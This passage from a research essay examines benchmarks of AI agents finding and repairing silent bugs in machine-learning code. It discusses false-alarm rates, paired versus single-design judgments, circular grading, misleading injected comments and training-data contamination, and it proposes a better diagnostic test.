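Researchers have measured such rates on other kinds of material. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra review scientific programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written, and also data sets with injected faults. For the data sets, Dong combined the model's review with conventional checks based on the data's documentation. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java programs against written requirements. The last column below applies the formula to their results, again assuming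 that 5% of the items are faulty:

| Material | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code, one reading (Dong) | 61.7% | 19.8% | 14% |
| Scientific code, any of eight readings (Dong) | 72.8% | 36.0% | 10% |
| Data sets, model and conventional checks (Dong) | 80.0% | 2.9% | 59% |
| Short programs (Farrag) | 99.2% | 5.9% | 47% |

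The model caught more bugs when it read the scientific code eight times, but each flag was less likely to be right. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem instead of the one step the code was meant to perform, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, partly because they didn't solve the whole problem.

Machine-learning repositories probably resemble the scientific code more than the short programs, because they seldom come with an exact statement of what each part should do. But nobody has measured the rate for them in the main tests. Researchers could measure it on BuggyMLE with little extra work, by giving the same agents its 22 existing clean repositories with the same prompt. At present, agents lose no credit for an unnecessary change unless it lowers the score. For example, Wu and colleagues' trained model received full credit on the program for detecting insults,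 although it needlessly changed the gradient scaling as well as removing the injected noise.

Other researchers have shown that including error-free material in a test is practical. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) injected 357 errors into 30 research papers and also gave the reviewing systems clean copies. Most of the systems had false-alarm rates below 10% on those copies. Gwardys ran torchtest2 on the fixed versions of code whose real bugs it could detect and got no false alarms.

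However, the items labeled sound must actually be sound. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often reject correct programs, especially when asked to explain and fix the code. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models, which rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs under the original scoring. But some of those programs were wrong, and the test code released for one collection never ran its checks. Correcting the labels and counting repeated programs only once lowered the rate to 5.9%. Dong also found that some flags on "clean" reports and data sets pointed to real defects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each document and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it was correct.

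The 17% figure applies to an agent that scans many repositories for unknown bugs. An engineer who asks for help usually has some reason to suspect a bug. If half of the repositories it checked contained a bug, 80% of the same model's flags would be correct. The lack of bug-free code is therefore a serious flaw in the evidence on noticing bugs, but a smaller one in the evidence on repairing a known failure.

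### Choosing between two designs and judging one

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of experiment designs, shows how much a comparison can help. It tests whether models can recognise a flaw in a machine-learning experiment before anyone runs it. The flaws are often ones that also make a training program's score misleading, such as leaked test data or an unfair comparison.

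The benchmark has 1,858 pairs of designs, based on 981 papers from three leading conferences. For each pair, Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details of one published experiment and turned them into a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long. The model then planned a single flaw and added it to a copy of the proposal. In a practice example, the flawed design tunes settings on the test set, which inflates the reported accuracy.

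Claude models then checked that the edit departed from the paper, changed the experiment that would be run, and left no telltale wording. The flaw also had to be recognisable from the proposal alone. The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, so the scores measure performance on the harder ones.

The model under test sees both designs and picks the sounder one. It then sees them again in the opposite order and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first design would score zero. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but only 43% of pairs, because its choice often depended on the order.

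The researchers also had models rate each design separately, from 0 to 100, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. A model counted as correct if it gave the original a higher average rating than the flawed version. Every model did worse this way than when it saw the two designs together. Opus 5 did best, at 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When shown both designs, the two strongest models chose correctly in 86 to 88% of single presentations, so Opus 5's advantage over guessing was about half as large when it rated the designs separately.

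Choosing between two versions of a design is easier than judging a single one, because the difference between them shows where to look. The typical edit changes about 21 words, or 2% of the text. The model can assume that one version of those words is worse and only has to decide which. With a single design, it must check all 1,050 words and decide whether anything in them is bad enough to matter.

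Even when a model rates each design separately, the task is easier than real review. The test counts a model as correct if it rates the original design 84 and the flawed one 82. But both ratings fall in the range that the instructions label "sound", so a reviewer who relied on them would approve the flawed experiment. To measure whether a model notices flaws, the test would have to count how many flawed designs it rejects and how many good ones it also rejects.

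Both models tested with hints did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. They therefore knew enough to recognise many flaws they had missed without the hints. They often mentioned the relevant problem but gave it too little weight, or preferred the flawed design because it sounded more specific or followed common practice.

Engineers sometimes have two versions to compare. If a program worked last week, they can check its version history for what has changed since, though the changes may run to hundreds of lines. The paired format is fairly realistic in that case, but less so for inherited code that may never have worked properly.

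#### How far people confirmed the flaws

People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs. Each reviewer first chose the better design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample had a larger share of hard pairs than the full benchmark. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%).

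That estimate may be somewhat high, because reviewers gave their verdict after seeing the answer. Before seeing it, they chose the original in only 59% of pairs. Reviewers preferred the flawed design 73 times, and in 46 of those cases they later accepted the pair as valid. Some had probably overlooked a real flaw, but others may have deferred to the answer. Only one person reviewed each pair, so we can't tell how often reviewers would agree.

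The 59% isn't a fair measure of human ability either. The sample favoured pairs that strong models had failed, and reviewers could answer "unclear". But the page highlighted every difference between the designs, and reviewers knew that one contained a flaw. Reviewers rejected or doubted roughly a third of the reviewed pairs that all three of the strongest baseline models got wrong, so some of the models' apparent errors are disputes about what good research looks like.

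### When one model writes and grades the bugs

In BuggyMLE's experiment on 200 repositories, Claude Opus 4.8 injected the bugs, identified which changes did harm, and reviewed the repairs. It based its review on the code changes and its earlier record of the bugs, without running new tests. If that record gave the wrong reason for the harm, the model could mark a correct repair as wrong. Other Claude models might also find its bugs easier to recognise.

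The best reply is that changes are counted as bugs based on the programs' measured behaviour, not the model's opinion. In the main benchmark, undoing all the injected changes brought each of the 22 programs back to within 0.007% of its clean score. The reviewer also can't pass a failed repair, because the score has to recover too.

There is also little sign that models are better at debugging bugs they wrote. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the three models that inserted most of the bugs in Bench the Weights, yet it recovered only 16% of the lost performance when repairing them. The benchmark scores the repaired network directly, so it needs no judge. Opus 4.6 wrote the flaws in Tampered ML and did poorly at spotting them, though removing the easy pairs may have lowered its score.

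A model may be worse at reviewing its own work. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed Dong's scientific programs, which it had written, its detection rate for faulty programs was 46.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. But Haiku is an older, smaller model and ran with different settings, so the gap may have nothing to do with authorship.

The objection to circular grading still applies where a result depends mostly on the judge's verdict. In BuggyMLE's ten-bug tier, Opus 5.5 restored the scores of 14 programs, but the judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, decided that 11 of them still contained a bug. This is some of the best evidence for the symptom view, and it depends on one small model's reading of the code. Humans checked how realistic BuggyMLE's bugs were, but not whether Haiku's verdicts were right.

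Having a second grader check a sample of those verdicts would help a great deal. Ebadian and colleagues did a similar check after using Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether models had explained a flaw correctly. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 regrade 160 of the explanations. Gemini agreed with 99% of the verdicts that an explanation was exactly right and with 71% of the others, while GPT-5.2 agreed with 91% and 95%, respectively.

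SilentTrain Bench is even more circular, since Muse Spark 1.1 created the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and reviewed the benchmark's quality. The researchers did require the reference solutions to score at least 0.9 when run against the real grader, and they also tested an outside model. Muse Spark's reviews were also useful in another benchmark from the same project, where they revealed that supposedly neutral files gave away the answers.

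### Artificial bugs and misleading comments

A major advantage of injected bugs is that the correct answer is known. With a real failure, the accepted explanation may be incomplete, and a different repair may be just as good.

Human ratings provide some evidence that BuggyMLE's individual bugs are realistic, but not that its mix of bugs matches the mix found in practice. Many real silent bugs are in distributed training, compilers or hardware, which BuggyMLE covers very little.

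A less obvious problem is that BuggyMLE's bugs often come with comments that give a plausible reason for the harmful change. Such comments were most common in the text competitions, where they accompanied 46.9% of the changes. In ordinary code, a comment usually describes what the author meant to do, so a mismatch between comment and code can help reveal a bug. In BuggyMLE, the model that injected the bugs also wrote these comments, so they match the faulty code.

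Such a comment could mislead an agent or help it by drawing attention to a suspicious line. Models in Tampered ML sometimes repeated the justification given for a flawed design as evidence in its favour. But when Daxerer and colleagues added useless code and generic comments such as "WARNING: do not modify" to LeetCode programs, accuracy barely changed. Those comments did not justify the faulty line, so the result is only partial evidence about comments that do. Running the same agents on BuggyMLE without the comments would show whether the comments make the benchmark harder or easier.

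### Code the models may have seen

If a program was in a model's training data, the model might reproduce the correct version instead of diagnosing the fault. The risk is clearest for the LeetCode programs, which come from a part of the data set intended for training code models. Daxerer and colleagues' rewritten versions reduce this risk but don't remove it.

BuggyMLE uses well-known Kaggle competitions, but the researchers built the repositories themselves, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the original lines. The models may still have learned what successful solutions to these competitions look like. A human expert would use such knowledge too, but there are no public solutions for a company's own data pipeline.

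The networks in Bench the Weights are public, but the agent can use the internet only to reach its own model, and it is unlikely to recall millions of exact weights. Memory can even do harm. In Tampered ML, a model claimed to remember the source paper, misquoted it and chose the flawed design.

Training exposure therefore can't explain most of the success on injected bugs. It remains a serious concern for real bugs from public projects, such as those in SilentTrain Bench, because the fix and often a discussion of it are online. Testing models only on bugs fixed after their training data ends would reduce the problem, but each new model with later training data would need newer bugs.

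### A test that would measure diagnosis

A better test would start with real failures from private projects. The organisers would save the code, data and logs as they stood when somebody first suspected a problem, before anyone added notes about the cause. At least one expert would then have to find the cause from that material alone, which would avoid the unsolvable problems that led OpenAI to drop OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

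The test would mix these failures with sound programs whose scores are disappointing for other reasons, such as noisy data or a hard problem. Agents would get the same prompt for both and could answer that they had found no bug. Half of the programs could have bugs, even if bugs are much rarer in practice, because the formula above can convert the results to any share of buggy code. But the agents must not know the proportion, or they could adjust how readily they report a bug.

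Measuring an agent's false-alarm rate well would take many bug-free programs. If the agent wrongly flagged 5 out of 100 such programs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 2% to 11%. If 5% of all programs had bugs and the agent flagged 80% of those, the share of its flags that were correct could range from about a quarter to three quarters across that interval.

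Each agent would also have a limit on reruns, based on the resources the original run used. The limit might allow three full runs, or one full run and many small experiments. Agents can learn to work within such limits. When Wu and colleagues cut the limit from 80 turns to 60 while training their small model, the share of attempts that hit the limit rose from 42% to 81% at first, then fell to 19% by the end of training.

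The agent would have to explain the cause as well as repair it. Ebadian and colleagues have good grading rules for this. They count an explanation as exact only if it names the right part of the experiment, what is wrong with it, and how that causes harm. The organisers could test the judge the way Farrag did, who mixed 30 genuine explanations with 30 that a model had rewritten to blame an unchanged line. Farrag's judges classified all 60 correctly.

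The agent could also predict the effect of its repair before trying it. For BuggyMLE's off-by-one label index, it might predict that correcting the index will leave the validation score near 0.95 and raise the test score from 0.017 to about the same level. The organisers could then run the program and compare the results with the prediction. A vague explanation would fail this check even if it sounded convincing, and so would a repair that raised the score for some other reason.

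Finally, experts who had never seen the code would get the same material, time and reruns as the agents. If two experts tried each of 50 failures and 50 sound programs, with up to eight hours per attempt, the work would take up to 1,600 hours. METR's RE-Bench used about 570 hours for 71 eight-hour expert attempts. Comparing the experts with the agents would show whether the agents fail because of their own weaknesses or because the saved files contain too little evidence.

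Keeping the failures private would prevent models from learning the answers, but outsiders couldn't check the failures. An independent evaluator with access to the company's code could run the test, publish the results and some examples, and keep the remaining cases private to test later models.
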